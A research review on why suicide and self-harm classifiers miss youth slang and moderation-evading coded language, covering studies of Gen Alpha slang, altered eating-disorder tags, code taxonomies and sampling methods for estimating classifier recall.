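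The classifier would have missed this person if it had received only the writer's own words. The multipliers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the cues are independent, which real cues rarely are. The example still shows why a retrained classifier should keep giving some weight to a phrase that is nearly always a joke. If it treated "I'm dead" as proof of humour, the other cues would also have to outweigh that.

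Sometimes a familiar word has a separate meaning. Qadir and colleagues discuss, as an example of hyperbole, an exchange in which athletes complain about running "suicides" on a track in the heat. "Suicides" is a common name for a sprint drill in American sport, so the athletes may be exaggerating their exhaustion but are using the word literally. The mention of a track and laps is enough to identify the drill.

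### Tests of Generation Alpha slang

Models also have to recognise expressions that are new to them. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested four language models on 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, people born since about 2010, and compared them with 24 young people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators. They scored both the models and the people on understanding each expression's basic meaning, understanding how that meaning changes between games, social media and video platforms, and recognising possible harmful uses.

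| Group or model | Basic meaning | Possible harm | Changes with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 11 to 14 | 98.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Moderators | 72.0% | 38.0% | 45.0% |
| Parents | 68.0% | 35.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude | 68.1% | 42.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4 | 64.2% | 38.4% | 52.3% |
| Gemini | 62.4% | 36.2% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3 | 58.3% | 32.5% | 42.1% |

The models interpreted the basic meanings about as well as the adults, but both did much worse at recognising harm. "Let him cook", for example, can encourage a skilled player or mock a bad one. A model that has learned only the encouraging sense would miss the mockery.

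This evidence is indirect because most of the examples concern bullying, exclusion or manipulation, and the study did not test whether anyone could identify a young person at risk of suicide. Parents and moderators who miss an insult may still notice when a child is in despair, especially if they know the child.

The gap between young people and everyone else is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Mehta and Giunchiglia judged the models' answers against interpretations that young people had validated, and focus groups of 24 young people of the same ages had helped to explain the expressions. If the young people tested were these same 24, they were partly being tested on their own answers. The young people tested also saw screenshots from the platforms, while the models received each expression without the surrounding conversation. However, the instructions told the models that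 the expression was Generation Alpha slang and asked about safety concerns, a hint that a classifier reading ordinary messages would not get.

The study's numbers do not all fit together, either. Claude scored 56.2% overall on changes in meaning with context, but its scores in a separate breakdown of context understanding were 71.2% for gaming, 68.9% for social settings and 62.3% for mixed ones. An average can't be lower than all its parts, so the two sets of scores must measure different things or contain an error. The other three models' scores have the same discrepancy.

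GPT-4 and Llama 3 are also old by the standards of late 2026. Current models were probably trained on many uses of these 100 expressions, along with explanations of them, and would likely score higher. A better test would use expressions that became popular after a model's training data ended.

Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, ran a more recent test. *The Slang Gap* (Montes Delijorge, 2026) reports that three free chatbots responded well to obvious distress but struggled when testers disguised a risk with Generation Alpha slang and coded phrases. This is weak evidence about classifiers, because the test concerned chatbots' replies and Alice has a commercial interest in the result. Still, it suggests that the problem has outlasted the models Mehta and Giunchiglia tested.

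### How long slang lasts

Linguists have long described slang as short-lived, but few studies measure how long individual terms last. *Niche as a determinant of word fate in online groups* (2010), a study of Usenet discussion groups, described the survival rate of new words as unknown. Later research often uses collections that favour long-lasting terms. The Urban Dictionary collection in *TFW, DamnGina, Juvie, and Hotsie-Totsie* (2017), with 128,807 words, leans towards long-lived slang over brief fads. *That's sick dude!* (2014) compared its results with a list of slang from 2002 to 2005 and removed entries that had lasted no more than a few months. A classifier is most likely to miss such short-lived terms, since they may disappear before anyone has labelled an example.

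Keidar, Opedal and colleagues (2022), in *Slangvolution*, measured change over a longer period. They compared 100 slang words with 100 standard words in tweets from 2010 and 2020, correcting for the growth of Twitter. For each word they calculated:

frequency shift = log(frequency in 2020 / frequency in 2010)

The average log change in frequency was −0.486 for slang words and 0.533 for standard words. If these are natural logarithms, the typical slang word became about 38% less common and the typical standard word about 70% more common. Slang words also had both the largest rises and the largest falls. A classifier trained in 2010 would therefore have learned some slang that people later almost stopped using, and would have lacked examples of slang that became popular after 2010.

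The same study found that slang words changed meaning less than standard words did. "Duckface", a pose for photographs, became much rarer but kept its meaning, while "inclusive" gained a new one. This finding applies only to purely slang words, because Keidar and colleagues left words with both slang and standard meanings, such as "tool", out of their main analysis. "Dead" also has both kinds of meaning, as do many of the words that crisis classifiers rely on, so the finding does not rule out that slang confuses classifiers by changing meaning. For purely slang words, the main difficulty is having recent examples.

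Comparing two years a decade apart also misses any word that appeared in 2013 and vanished by 2016. The researchers excluded expressions of more than one word, which made up 45% of their slang dictionary (2,169 of 4,828 entries). Teenagers often use such phrases to express distress or humour.

Old slang data still has some value. *Tracing Semantic Variation in Slang* (2022) describes models that used the earlier slang meanings of words to predict variation in newer ones. Their predictions improved when they were given older meanings, including some from more than 100 years earlier. New meanings often seem to build on old ones, so deleting every outdated example could remove information that helps a model interpret later changes in meaning.

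These studies concern slang in general. Little research has measured how quickly teenagers' expressions of distress change, so there is no good basis for estimating how many months it takes for a crisis classifier's slang data to go out of date. The time probably varies by expression. "I'm dead" has been a joke for years, while a phrase from a popular video may change meaning within a school term.

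### Young people and adults as annotators

New slang is also difficult for the people who label training data. In Mehta and Giunchiglia's study, parents understood 31% of expressions that were less than three months old, compared with 68% of the full set. Adults who label messages may be least reliable on the newest expressions, where accurate labels would help the classifier most.

Young people and adult annotators can also disagree about messages they both understand. In the donated Instagram data, participants marked 12 conversations as self-injury, while research assistants marked 394. The participants may have overlooked real risk because they were used to this language, or the assistants may have taken jokes literally. The two groups may also have understood the task differently. Participants were marking conversations that felt unsafe, and a friend's disclosure in a supportive conversation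 may not have felt that way. Age alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, because the research assistants were undergraduates and some may have been barely older than the participants.

Neither group's labels show who was in danger. Qadir and colleagues recommend getting labels from participants or clinicians. They also cite earlier work in which models trained on labels from people with direct experience tended to do better than those trained on outsiders' labels.

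Developers could divide the work, as in the Nigerian Pidgin project. Young people would explain what an expression means and how tone changes its meaning, and clinicians would then judge the risk in the full conversation. The young people could work from invented examples, so they would not have to read other teenagers' disclosures. Researchers would still need to train classifiers on each kind of label and compare their recall on the same at-risk messages, which none of these studies did.

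## Coded language used to avoid moderation

Slang changes with young people's tastes, and algospeak also changes in response to moderation. Researchers have studied algospeak mainly through hashtags, interviews and COVID-19 misinformation. This evidence is indirect because none of it measures how many at-risk people a crisis classifier misses.

### The substitution cycle

The cycle usually starts when a platform restricts a word by removing posts that contain it, blocking searches for it or showing the posts to fewer people. Some users switch to a substitute, and others copy it if they can tell what it means. Once the substitute becomes common enough, the platform starts restricting it too. Users then move on to another term, or the substitute becomes so widely known that people keep using it as an ordinary word.

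The adjective "unalive" dates from the 1820s, and a 2013 episode of the cartoon *Ultimate Spider-Man* used it as a verb in a joke about avoiding the word "kill". TikTok users started using "unalive" after the platform removed the hashtag for suicide and took down videos that used the word "suicide". The Daily Beast's *Gen Z Won’t Let TikTok Stop Them From Talking About Suicide* was an early report of the change. Use of "unalive" on TikTok grew in early 2022 and spread to other sites.

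In June 2022, researchers searched TikTok for 70 coded terms. Searches for two phrases that sound like words for suicide returned no videos, only a crisis line or a reminder of the platform's rules, while searches for "unalive" still returned videos. These results show how TikTok handled searches, but not whether its classifiers flagged posts containing "unalive".

"Unalive" has since become an ordinary word for some young people. The Independent's *From ‘unalive’ to ‘Let’s go Brandon’* describes pupils learning English in Jersey City who know "unalive" but may never have heard "suicide". Merriam-Webster quotes someone whose grandmother almost "unalived" them for forgetting to buy bread. In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024), the anthropology professor Kendra Calhoun says that some substitutes are popular only briefly, and names "unalive"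 as one that lasted.

A classifier's likely error changes as a coded word spreads. When the word is new, the classifier has no examples of it and misses people who use it seriously. By the time the word is in dictionaries, examples are common, but many are jokes, so "unalive" causes the same false alarms as "I'm dead". A developer who adds a term late may get those false alarms after missing the early messages.

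Users may also replace words that a platform never restricted. Calhoun points out that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation, so users have to guess what it removes. One creator who spoke openly about abortion rights on TikTok was surprised that others thought they needed code words.

### Codes for everyone and codes for a few

According to *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026), algospeak is meant for a wide audience, unlike traditional secret codes, which are meant to keep other people out. It therefore rarely stays secret for long. Newspapers and dictionaries explain the popular terms, and developers can add those explanations and examples to their training data.

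Small communities have other reasons to use codes. *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* describes terms in self-harm communities on Tumblr that mean little to outsiders. The terms may help keep self-harm secret, and such slang also strengthens a group's identity. A code shared by five friends might appear in only a few dozen messages, and newspapers won't explain it, so annotators may mistake those messages for ordinary conversation and label them "no risk".

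*Digital mental health and hidden support* examined posts from self-injury communities on TikTok. Users often used metaphors for scars, and 82% of post titles did not mention mental illness. None of the posts carried a sensitive-content notice from TikTok. The study suggests that the indirect wording may be the reason, but it did not compare these posts with plainly worded ones, which TikTok might also have left without a notice.

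### Instagram after the restrictions of 2012

The best evidence that restrictions change people's wording comes from eating-disorder communities on Instagram. In about April 2012, Instagram blocked searches for several tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied what happened next in about 2.5 million posts. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) used the same collection to follow 17 restricted tags and 672 altered versions of them from 2011 to 2014.

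Altered tags became more common over time, and their spelling moved further from the original. Stewart and colleagues measured the change in spelling with edit distance, the smallest number of letters you must add, remove or replace to turn one word into another. For example, the distance from "color" to "kolur" is 2.

Twitter did not restrict these tags, which makes it a useful comparison. Altered tags appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts and 15.0% of a sample of 4,043 tweets. After the restrictions, their share rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but did not change significantly on Twitter. The two sites had different users, and the Twitter sample began only three months before the restrictions, but a general fashion for altered spellings would probably have appeared on both.

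The evidence that spellings became more extreme is weaker. At edit distances of 3 and 4, the most common tag was the name of a community with digits added. Part of the increase may therefore come from one popular tag rather than from users inventing stranger spellings.

Newcomers used the most altered tags and tended to return to standard spellings as they stayed longer. They may have wanted to show that they belonged. Stewart and colleagues also suggest that some apparent newcomers were people who had returned with new accounts after Instagram banned them.

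According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts with altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider eating-disorder community. The posts that were hardest to find by their tags were thus more likely to contain signs of risk. This does not show that the restrictions made anyone more unwell, since people in greater distress may have been more determined to keep posting.

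*Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (2021), a systematic review, reports that tags with extra letters or unrelated words also appeared after Instagram blocked searches for the main self-harm tag. The number of search results for each new tag grew substantially over 150 days. *Social Media Use and Mental Health* adds that researchers found ten such tags in a sample of 201 posts from June 2014. One popular tag, a name for the wider community, had about 900,000 search results. Only a third of the tags triggered a content warning, but this share of tags doesn't measure recall for posts or people.

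Some users later stopped using tags altogether. Gerrard's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes people who posted about eating disorders without hashtags or other written clues. A text classifier cannot detect such posts, even with an up-to-date vocabulary.

### Why people use codes

Many people use coded language because they expect a platform to remove harmless posts. In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators who had used algospeak in videos on subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ+ life, comedy and books. The creators wanted to get past moderation they considered unfair while still letting their audience find and understand their videos. One said TikTok had removed an educational video about sexual assault as bullying because its text included the word "harassment". The video stayed up once the creator partly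 censored the word.

The creators also noticed that TikTok came to recognise their substitutes, so they kept changing them. Their accounts illustrate this cycle well but don't show how common it is, because the researchers chose people who already used algospeak and only 19 of the 198 they contacted took part. The creators were also guessing at how TikTok's moderation worked.

Calhoun found that people from all backgrounds censored their own wording, but those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. Some of these people also write in dialects that classifiers handle poorly, so a classifier may have to interpret both dialect and coded language in the same message.

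Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, asked people about the stricter rules that several platforms introduced in 2019. They surveyed 5,294 people between March and June 2022 and interviewed 17. Survey respondents were 18.9 years old on average, and 95% had a history of self-harm.

Opinion on the rules was almost evenly divided, with 49.8% saying that they made social media safer. About 35% said that the rules had changed what they saw, and about 10% that they had changed what they posted. Almost four in five thought that restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated. Many respondents had lost posts about getting better:

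| Reason for removing or censoring a post | Respondents affected | Share of those affected who found it harmful or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | 12% | 59% |
| Visible healed scars | 21% | 90% |
| Recovery, awareness or positive mental health | 21% | 87% |

The paper's summary says that about 90% of people who had posts removed by platforms found the removal harmful. That figure holds for posts that showed scars and roughly holds for recovery posts, but the share was much lower for posts about self-harm itself. The respondents were volunteers and fewer than 5% were men or boys, so the figures do not represent social media users in general.

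Unclear rules add to the problem. *Experiences of moderation, moderators, and moderating by online users* (Haime, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 people. One had written blog posts about depression and self-harm that the site would not publish, and could not work out which words had caused the rejection. Another had asked "what is the point?" on a forum, and felt "like a criminal" after moderators deleted the post and sent information about support.

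Codes are also common in posts about recovery. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) lists ten altered eating-disorder tags on TikTok. Of their 636 appearances, at least 337 (53%) were alongside a recovery tag. This is partly to be expected, because some of the ten were misspellings of "recovery". Two others appeared mostly with a tag for venting distress and rarely with the recovery tag. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) also reports that videos with altered tags were largely about recovery and awareness, but it relied on GPT-4's summaries of the video descriptions, which could have left out less typical posts.

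*Social Media Usage and Development of Psychiatric Disorders in Childhood and Adolescence* reports that young people who share images of self-injury often want to belong to a group that understands them or to speak anonymously. Coded language can serve both purposes because it signals membership and means little to a parent who happens to see it.

Most people who use codes are probably not trying to hide from help. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, a third of respondents had contacted one of the professional services that platforms suggested, and 80% said they would be more likely to seek or accept help if they could send messages instead of phoning a helpline. Neither figure is specific to people who use codes. Some people do want to be left alone, and one person interviewed by Haime and colleagues found it intrusive and overwhelming to receive many supportive messages during a crisis.

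### How far people can alter a message

A code is useful only if its intended readers understand it. Fillies and colleagues tested how this limits algospeak, using COVID-19 misinformation, not crisis messages. They wrote 20 short false statements and had GPT-4o pick the words that most affected its judgement. A researcher then altered those words in seven ways, including respellings, abbreviations, emoji and code words. The researcher applied each kind of alteration at five levels, up to about half of each sentence, producing 700 sentences.

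Seven language models judged whether sentences with altered wording contained misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to restore the original words. Detection fell significantly as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration type. Code words reduced detection the most. Familiar respellings, such as a digit in place of a similar-looking letter, had little effect, probably because many of them appeared in the models' training data.

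Comprehension also fell, significantly in 33 of the 49 combinations. When a single code word replaced an original word, GPT-4o-mini restored the original only 40% of the time. So this kind of alteration, which hid the meaning best from a detector, was also very hard to understand for a reader who did not know the code.

Fillies and colleagues describe the loss of understanding with an S-shaped curve:

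share of readers who understand = 1 / (1 + e^(a(d − m)))

Here d is the amount of alteration, m is the amount at which half the readers still understand, and a sets how steeply the curve falls. This is the logistic function that many classifiers use for their scores, reversed so that it falls. The first changes barely affect understanding because the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. Near m, each further change loses many readers. Well beyond m, further changes have little effect because few readers still understand.

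The value of m depends on what the readers share with the writer. In this invented example, m is 2 for strangers and 4 for close friends, while a is 1.5 for both.

| Amount of alteration | Strangers who understand | Close friends who understand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 100% |
| 1 | 82% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 18% | 82% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% |

Coded terms that spread widely tend to be easy to guess, as "unalive" is, while a small group can use codes that no outsider would recognise. Classifiers trained on public algospeak may therefore do well on the codes that are easiest to learn but still miss private ones.

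The same type of curve described detection fairly well for most kinds of alteration, but the exact numbers are uncertain because each curve is based on only six points. The paper's two estimates of how many code words it took before GPT-4o-mini missed half the sentences differ by about one word. Detection probably fell faster than it would in ordinary writing, because the researcher altered the words that mattered most to a model first.

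The study included no human readers. Its test of understanding required an almost exact match with the original word, so a model that answered with a synonym could fail despite understanding the sentence. All 20 statements were false, so a model that treated any strange-looking sentence as misinformation would have scored well, and the test could not measure false alarms.

The theory also assumes a malicious writer who wants to reach as many people as possible. Someone in distress may be writing to one friend and not care whether anyone else understands. A message to a chatbot is meant for a language model, so a person who wants a useful answer has some reason to use words the model can interpret.

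### Classifying codes by how they work

A list of coded terms goes out of date as people replace them, but the ways of making a code change more slowly. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), researchers sorted codes by how a reader recovers the meaning, whatever the subject or the writer's reason. Their taxonomy has 11 classes, which they divide into 33 narrower types:

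| What the writer does | Classes |
|---|---|
| Changes the form of a word | Respelling, sound-alikes, shortening, rule-based ciphers, newly built words |
| Gives an existing word or symbol another meaning | Reassigned words, emoji and other symbols |
| Refers to something indirectly | Nicknames for people or organisations, roundabout descriptions, metaphor |
| Changes language or script | Translation and transliteration |

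The grouping in the left column is simplified, and a code can belong to several classes. Of the 1,737 coded expressions in the researchers' data, 257 (15%) combined at least two classes. A reader can work out "unalive", a newly built word, from its parts. An everyday word given a new meaning has no such clues, so a classifier has to rely on the rest of the conversation.

To test the taxonomy, two annotators marked coded expressions in 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts. Three language models then looked for the same expressions, with and without a description of the taxonomy's classes. With the description, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the expressions instead of 48%, but only 71% of the expressions it flagged were correct, down from 79%. The share found rose by about four percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about six for DeepSeek V4. GPT-5.4 did worse with some older taxonomies than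 with none, perhaps because they covered too few kinds of code.

These results provide little evidence about private codes, because the researchers found many of the posts by searching for known coded terms, and the annotators could mark only what they recognised. Coded language appeared in 45% of the posts. It is far rarer on an ordinary platform, so precision would be lower there.

People who use coded language are not necessarily at risk. Firoozfar and colleagues stress that an expression's class does not show why a person used it, and that vulnerable people use codes to protect themselves. A crisis service could use the taxonomy to decide which messages need a closer look, but it would still have to judge risk separately.

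### Whether restricting words lowers recall

Critics of word-level restriction can argue that it causes some of the misses that platforms then have to correct. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of at-risk messages with a plain word and 30% of those with a new substitute. If a restriction leads half of the people at risk to switch, recall falls from 90% to 60%. If a tenth switch, it falls to 84%. Recall recovers when the developer adds the substitute, but may fall again when users move on to another.

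The comparison between Instagram and Twitter supports the first step of this argument, that restrictions lead people to change their wording, but how much this lowers crisis recall is unknown. People choose hashtags partly so that others can find their posts, and they may alter a tag without changing how they describe their feelings in the post itself. Restrictions can also lead some people to stop posting. This does not lower recall, because there are no messages for the classifier to miss, but the platform can no longer detect that these people need help.

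The case for restriction is that the posts can harm the people who see them. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, about three quarters of respondents with a history of self-harm said they had harmed themselves more severely after seeing such content online. Most had come across it without searching for it, and 17% were ten or younger when they first saw it. Some interviewees said descriptions had given them new ideas, and one person Haime and colleagues interviewed had self-harmed after one video led to others. Researchers call the spread of self-harm from one person to another "contagion".

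These accounts do not prove that the content caused the harm, since people already at greater risk may look at more of it. Still, the possible harm is serious, and some interviewees said graphic material had become harder to find after 2019. A platform that stopped restricting such material to keep its users' vocabulary stable would take a considerable risk with young viewers.

The case for restriction is much stronger for graphic images and harmful tips than for words alone. One person whom Haime and colleagues interviewed would report images but not a message from someone who felt suicidal, because the sender might need someone to talk to. A word filter can't tell a disclosure or a recovery story from a harmful tip, because all three may contain the same word. It can also fail to stop harmful posts. An interviewee in Marchant and colleagues' study pointed out that a post using a sound-alike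 for "suicide" may escape review and remain visible to everyone.

Platforms can also detect a word without banning it. The Georgia Tech team proposed leaving tags searchable but showing links to help organisations first, and suggesting recovery-related terms in the search box. Users would then have less reason to invent substitutes. This would not protect people who see harmful posts in a recommended feed, so platforms would still need to remove those posts or stop recommending them. The links would also have to be useful. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, more than half of respondents felt that the services they were shown were not relevant to them.

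No one else reads a user's messages in a private conversation with a chatbot, so contagion is not a reason to block them. Users may still fear that the chatbot will end the conversation or that the company will alert a parent. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether such responses lead people to disguise what they tell a chatbot.

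## Measuring recall when missed messages are never seen

A classifier can miss new slang or coded language while its reported recall stays high. Recall is measured on a test set, which developers often build from messages that contain crisis keywords, come from forums about suicide or have already triggered the classifier. These test sets rarely include wording that nobody thought to search for.

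### A million messages

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages come from people at risk. The classifier flags 800 of them, so its true recall is 80%. The developer then gathers a test set by searching for crisis keywords. The search finds all 800 at-risk messages that the classifier caught, because they contain those keywords, but only 20 of the 200 it missed. On this test set the classifier catches 800 of 820, a recall of 98%.

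A test set made up only of flagged messages would show 100% recall, whatever the true figure. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) used detectors for risky chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to be conscious. On outside collections of conversations, they checked only the replies that the detectors had flagged, and they acknowledge that they cannot calculate recall this way.

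Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to recall, because a system that flagged nothing would be right about 99.9% of the million messages. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a ten-keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. It was almost 95% accurate but found only 33% of the toxic comments. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and recall.

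Reviewers can estimate recall by reading a random sample of unflagged messages. In the example, 200 of the 995,000 unflagged messages are from people at risk, so reviewers who read 10,000 would find about two. If they found exactly two, they would correctly estimate recall at 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 97%. About 13% of the time, they would find no missed cases and recall would appear to be perfect.

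Wei and colleagues calculate that if one unflagged item in 1,000 is a miss, estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96,000 labels. Misses in the example are five times rarer, so the same formula gives about 480,000 labels, or 320,000 after correcting for drawing so many from a limited pool.

### How datasets leave out unfamiliar wording

Test sets gathered by keyword or forum over-represent explicit wording, just as training sets do, and labelling rules can add to the bias. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) describes posts collected from r/SuicideWatch and other Reddit forums. Annotators labelled a post suicidal if it contained an overt intention, a past attempt or a concrete plan. The other label was for public matters and casual conversation with no mention of suicidal thoughts. A post that only hints at risk fits neither description.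 If annotators put it in the second group, a classifier that misses it is scored as correct.

Hospital records have a similar problem. In *Before the Labels*, Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) audited ScAN, a collection of 12,759 clinical notes from a Boston hospital. Its creators selected hospital stays by diagnosis codes for suicide and overdose. The paper cites an earlier estimate that such codes capture about 3% of suicidal ideation and 19% of attempts. The collection therefore can't show how a classifier would do on the many cases that nobody coded.

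One annotator labelled the notes, and a physician independently reviewed 2.6% of them. A classifier built alongside the collection merges "unsure" attempts with negative ones, so it can count a real but poorly documented attempt as negative. No racial or ethnic group other than White has more than 22 admissions, which is too few to compare recall between groups. The notes are mostly in clinicians' words, so they would reveal little about dialect even if the groups were larger. Garg and colleagues did not train a classifier, so they could not measure how much these choices affect recall.

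Researchers who study abusive language have measured the effect of biased test sets more directly. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, labelled 30,000 random tweets from Nigeria, in English, Nigerian Pidgin and other languages. About 94% of the hateful tweets contained none of the keywords that the team had used to gather its first training examples. The best detectors had an average precision of 83% to 90% on selected test sets and 34% on the random tweets. (Average precision summarises how precise a detector is across all levels of recall.)

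For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022. They report that publicly available hate speech detectors had an average precision of 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on sentences written to test specific skills.

These drops are indirect evidence and overstate the effect of unfamiliar wording, because average precision is lower when the target is rarer. In the Nigerian study, half the tweets in one selected test set were hateful, compared with 0.16% of the random sample. The random sample had only about 48 hateful tweets, so the share of them without keywords is uncertain. Still, a keyword search would have missed nearly all of these tweets.

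Testing on a second dataset helps only if it was gathered differently. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) describes research in which models trained on explicit abuse did well on other datasets of explicit abuse. To avoid collecting only abuse that contains keywords, *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of abuse directed at chatbots, samples from six groups of conversations with different shares of sentences containing keywords, including a group with none. This was practical because 5% to 30% of what users say to chatbots is abusive, according to earlier work it cites. For crisis detection, the group without keywords would have to be enormous to include enough people at risk.

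### Sampling unflagged messages by score

Reviewers can find more missed cases with the same number of labels if they concentrate on unflagged messages with fairly high scores. They then have to correct for having looked harder there. Each at-risk message they find counts as 1/π messages, where π is the chance that it entered the sample:

estimated missed cases, M = sum of 1/π over the at-risk messages found

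estimated recall = F / (F + M)

F is the number of at-risk messages the classifier flagged. The table applies this to the 995,000 unflagged messages, with 10,000 labels divided among three score bands.

| Score band | Messages | At risk | Labelled | At-risk messages found, on average | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 120 | 5,000 | 30 | 4 |
| Middle | 75,000 | 50 | 3,000 | 2 | 25 |
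| Low | 900,000 | 30 | 2,000 | 0.07 | 450 |

Reviewers would now expect to find about 32 missed cases instead of two. But the sample from the low band will usually contain none of its 30 cases. A typical estimate is therefore 170 missed cases and a recall of 82%, which is slightly too high. About one time in 15, reviewers would find a case in the low band, which would count as 450 and push the estimated recall down to about 56%. The estimate of missed cases is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off.

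This weakness matters most for dialect and coded language. A classifier may give a very low score to a message with unfamiliar wording, and reviewers check the lowest-scoring messages least.

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that sampling by views and risk score found 6 to 11 times as much violating content as sampling by views alone. A small constant in the formula gives even the lowest-scoring content some chance of selection. In a simulation, they made the risk score less informative, as language change might. The estimates remained unbiased, but the confidence interval widened by up to 63%. Relying too heavily on the score also made the interval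 nearly three times as wide as under a moderate setting.

Dividing messages into groups before sampling by score can help when the scores are poor. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this on six datasets, none of them crisis messages. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone was no better than random sampling, while the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient. On handwritten digits, sampling by score alone did better than the combined method. A crisis service could group messages by region or language, so that some from each group are labeled even if they score low.

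Outsiders can estimate recall this way too. Wei and colleagues labelled 400 visible comments in each of six Reddit forums and compared the personal attacks they found with the number of comments moderators had removed. Estimated recall ranged from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was an attack. Samples of 400 were enough because attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of the visible comments, whereas missed cases in the million-message example make up only 0.02% of the unflagged messages.

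### Using a language model to label the sample

A language model can label far more messages than people can, but its false alarms can outnumber the few at-risk messages the classifier missed. Suppose the model correctly marks every at-risk message and wrongly marks just 0.1% of the others. Among the 995,000 unflagged messages, it would mark the 200 real cases and about 995 false ones. Estimated recall would then be 40%, when the true figure is 80%.

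Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the labelling model's recall and f is its false-alarm rate. When f is five times the true rate, as in this example, a small error in f makes the result badly wrong, so people need to confirm each case the labelling model finds. To correct for cases where the labelling model misses the same unfamiliar wording as the classifier, they also need to read messages that neither system flagged.

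Stamatis and colleagues did both in their audit of the chatbot Ash. The three failures described earlier were of the whole system, and the classifier alone missed many more sessions. Psychologists confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 sessions that the classifier had not flagged, and the chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of these. In one conversation, a user explained a private code of shapes and colours. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly.

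The classifier and the language-model judge both flagged 456 sessions. The judge's flags included 536 confirmed or possible cases, so the classifier caught at most 85% of them, and fewer if some of the 456 were false alarms. The published results do not give the classifier's recall across all sessions.

Clinicians also read 600 random conversations without knowing what either system had decided. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the judge had flagged all six. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's recall runs from 54% to 100%. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six, so Stamatis and colleagues put an upper limit of 0.5% on the share of all conversations in which the whole system fails. (When a sample of n contains no failures, the upper limit is about 3/n.) But only about 1% of conversations contained any risk, so a failure rate of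 0.5% would mean that the system failed in about half of the conversations that did.

### Privacy and consent

Reviewers checking a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would read about 9,998 from people who were not at risk. Many of those people would not expect a stranger to read their private conversations with a chatbot. Stamatis and colleagues used only conversations from people who had agreed to share data for research, and they note that these users may differ from others in distress or trust. People who use codes because they fear being watched seem especially unlikely to agree to share their data.

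Public messages are easier to collect, but the people who wrote them may not have agreed to take part in research. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) describes a dataset of messages from public Chinese-language Telegram groups. Its creators share the data only with researchers who provide identification and sign an agreement. They also assessed annotators' mental health before, during and after the work.

Removing names from messages protects the people who wrote them, but it also prevents reviewers from contacting anyone at risk whom the classifier missed. A service that keeps names could offer help, though possibly days after the message. It would have to tell users that reviewers might act on their messages, and decide before the audit when reviewers should do so.

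### Other ways to find missed cases

A test set split by date uses older messages for training and newer ones for testing. This can reveal a drop in performance that a random split would hide by putting the same slang in both parts. It fails if researchers find the newer messages with the old keyword list. Other changes can also affect the result, as the death of Robin Williams may have done in the later test by Burnap and colleagues. With large language models, the general training data may already include text from the test period. Their score would then show how well they handle language they have seen, while the developer needs to know how well they will handle next year's language.

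Developers can also use paired rewrites, as in the dialect tests of safety filters. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 American clinicians and trainees put fixed statements about risk factors, such as hopelessness, into their own words. Their paper, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, evaluated a chatbot's replies, but the same messages could test a classifier. The participants' median age was 44, and 79% were white, so their wording probably included little youth slang and few regional dialects. Paired tests also measure only the difference in a classifier's results between two wordings. To estimate recall on a platform, a developer would need to know how often people there use each wording.

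Another way to estimate recall is to use cases identified independently of the classifier. If helpline counsellors record suicide risk in 100 conversations and the classifier flags 70 of them, its estimated recall is 70%. This estimate is too high if counsellors miss the same coded wording, or if they see the classifier's flag before they write their notes.

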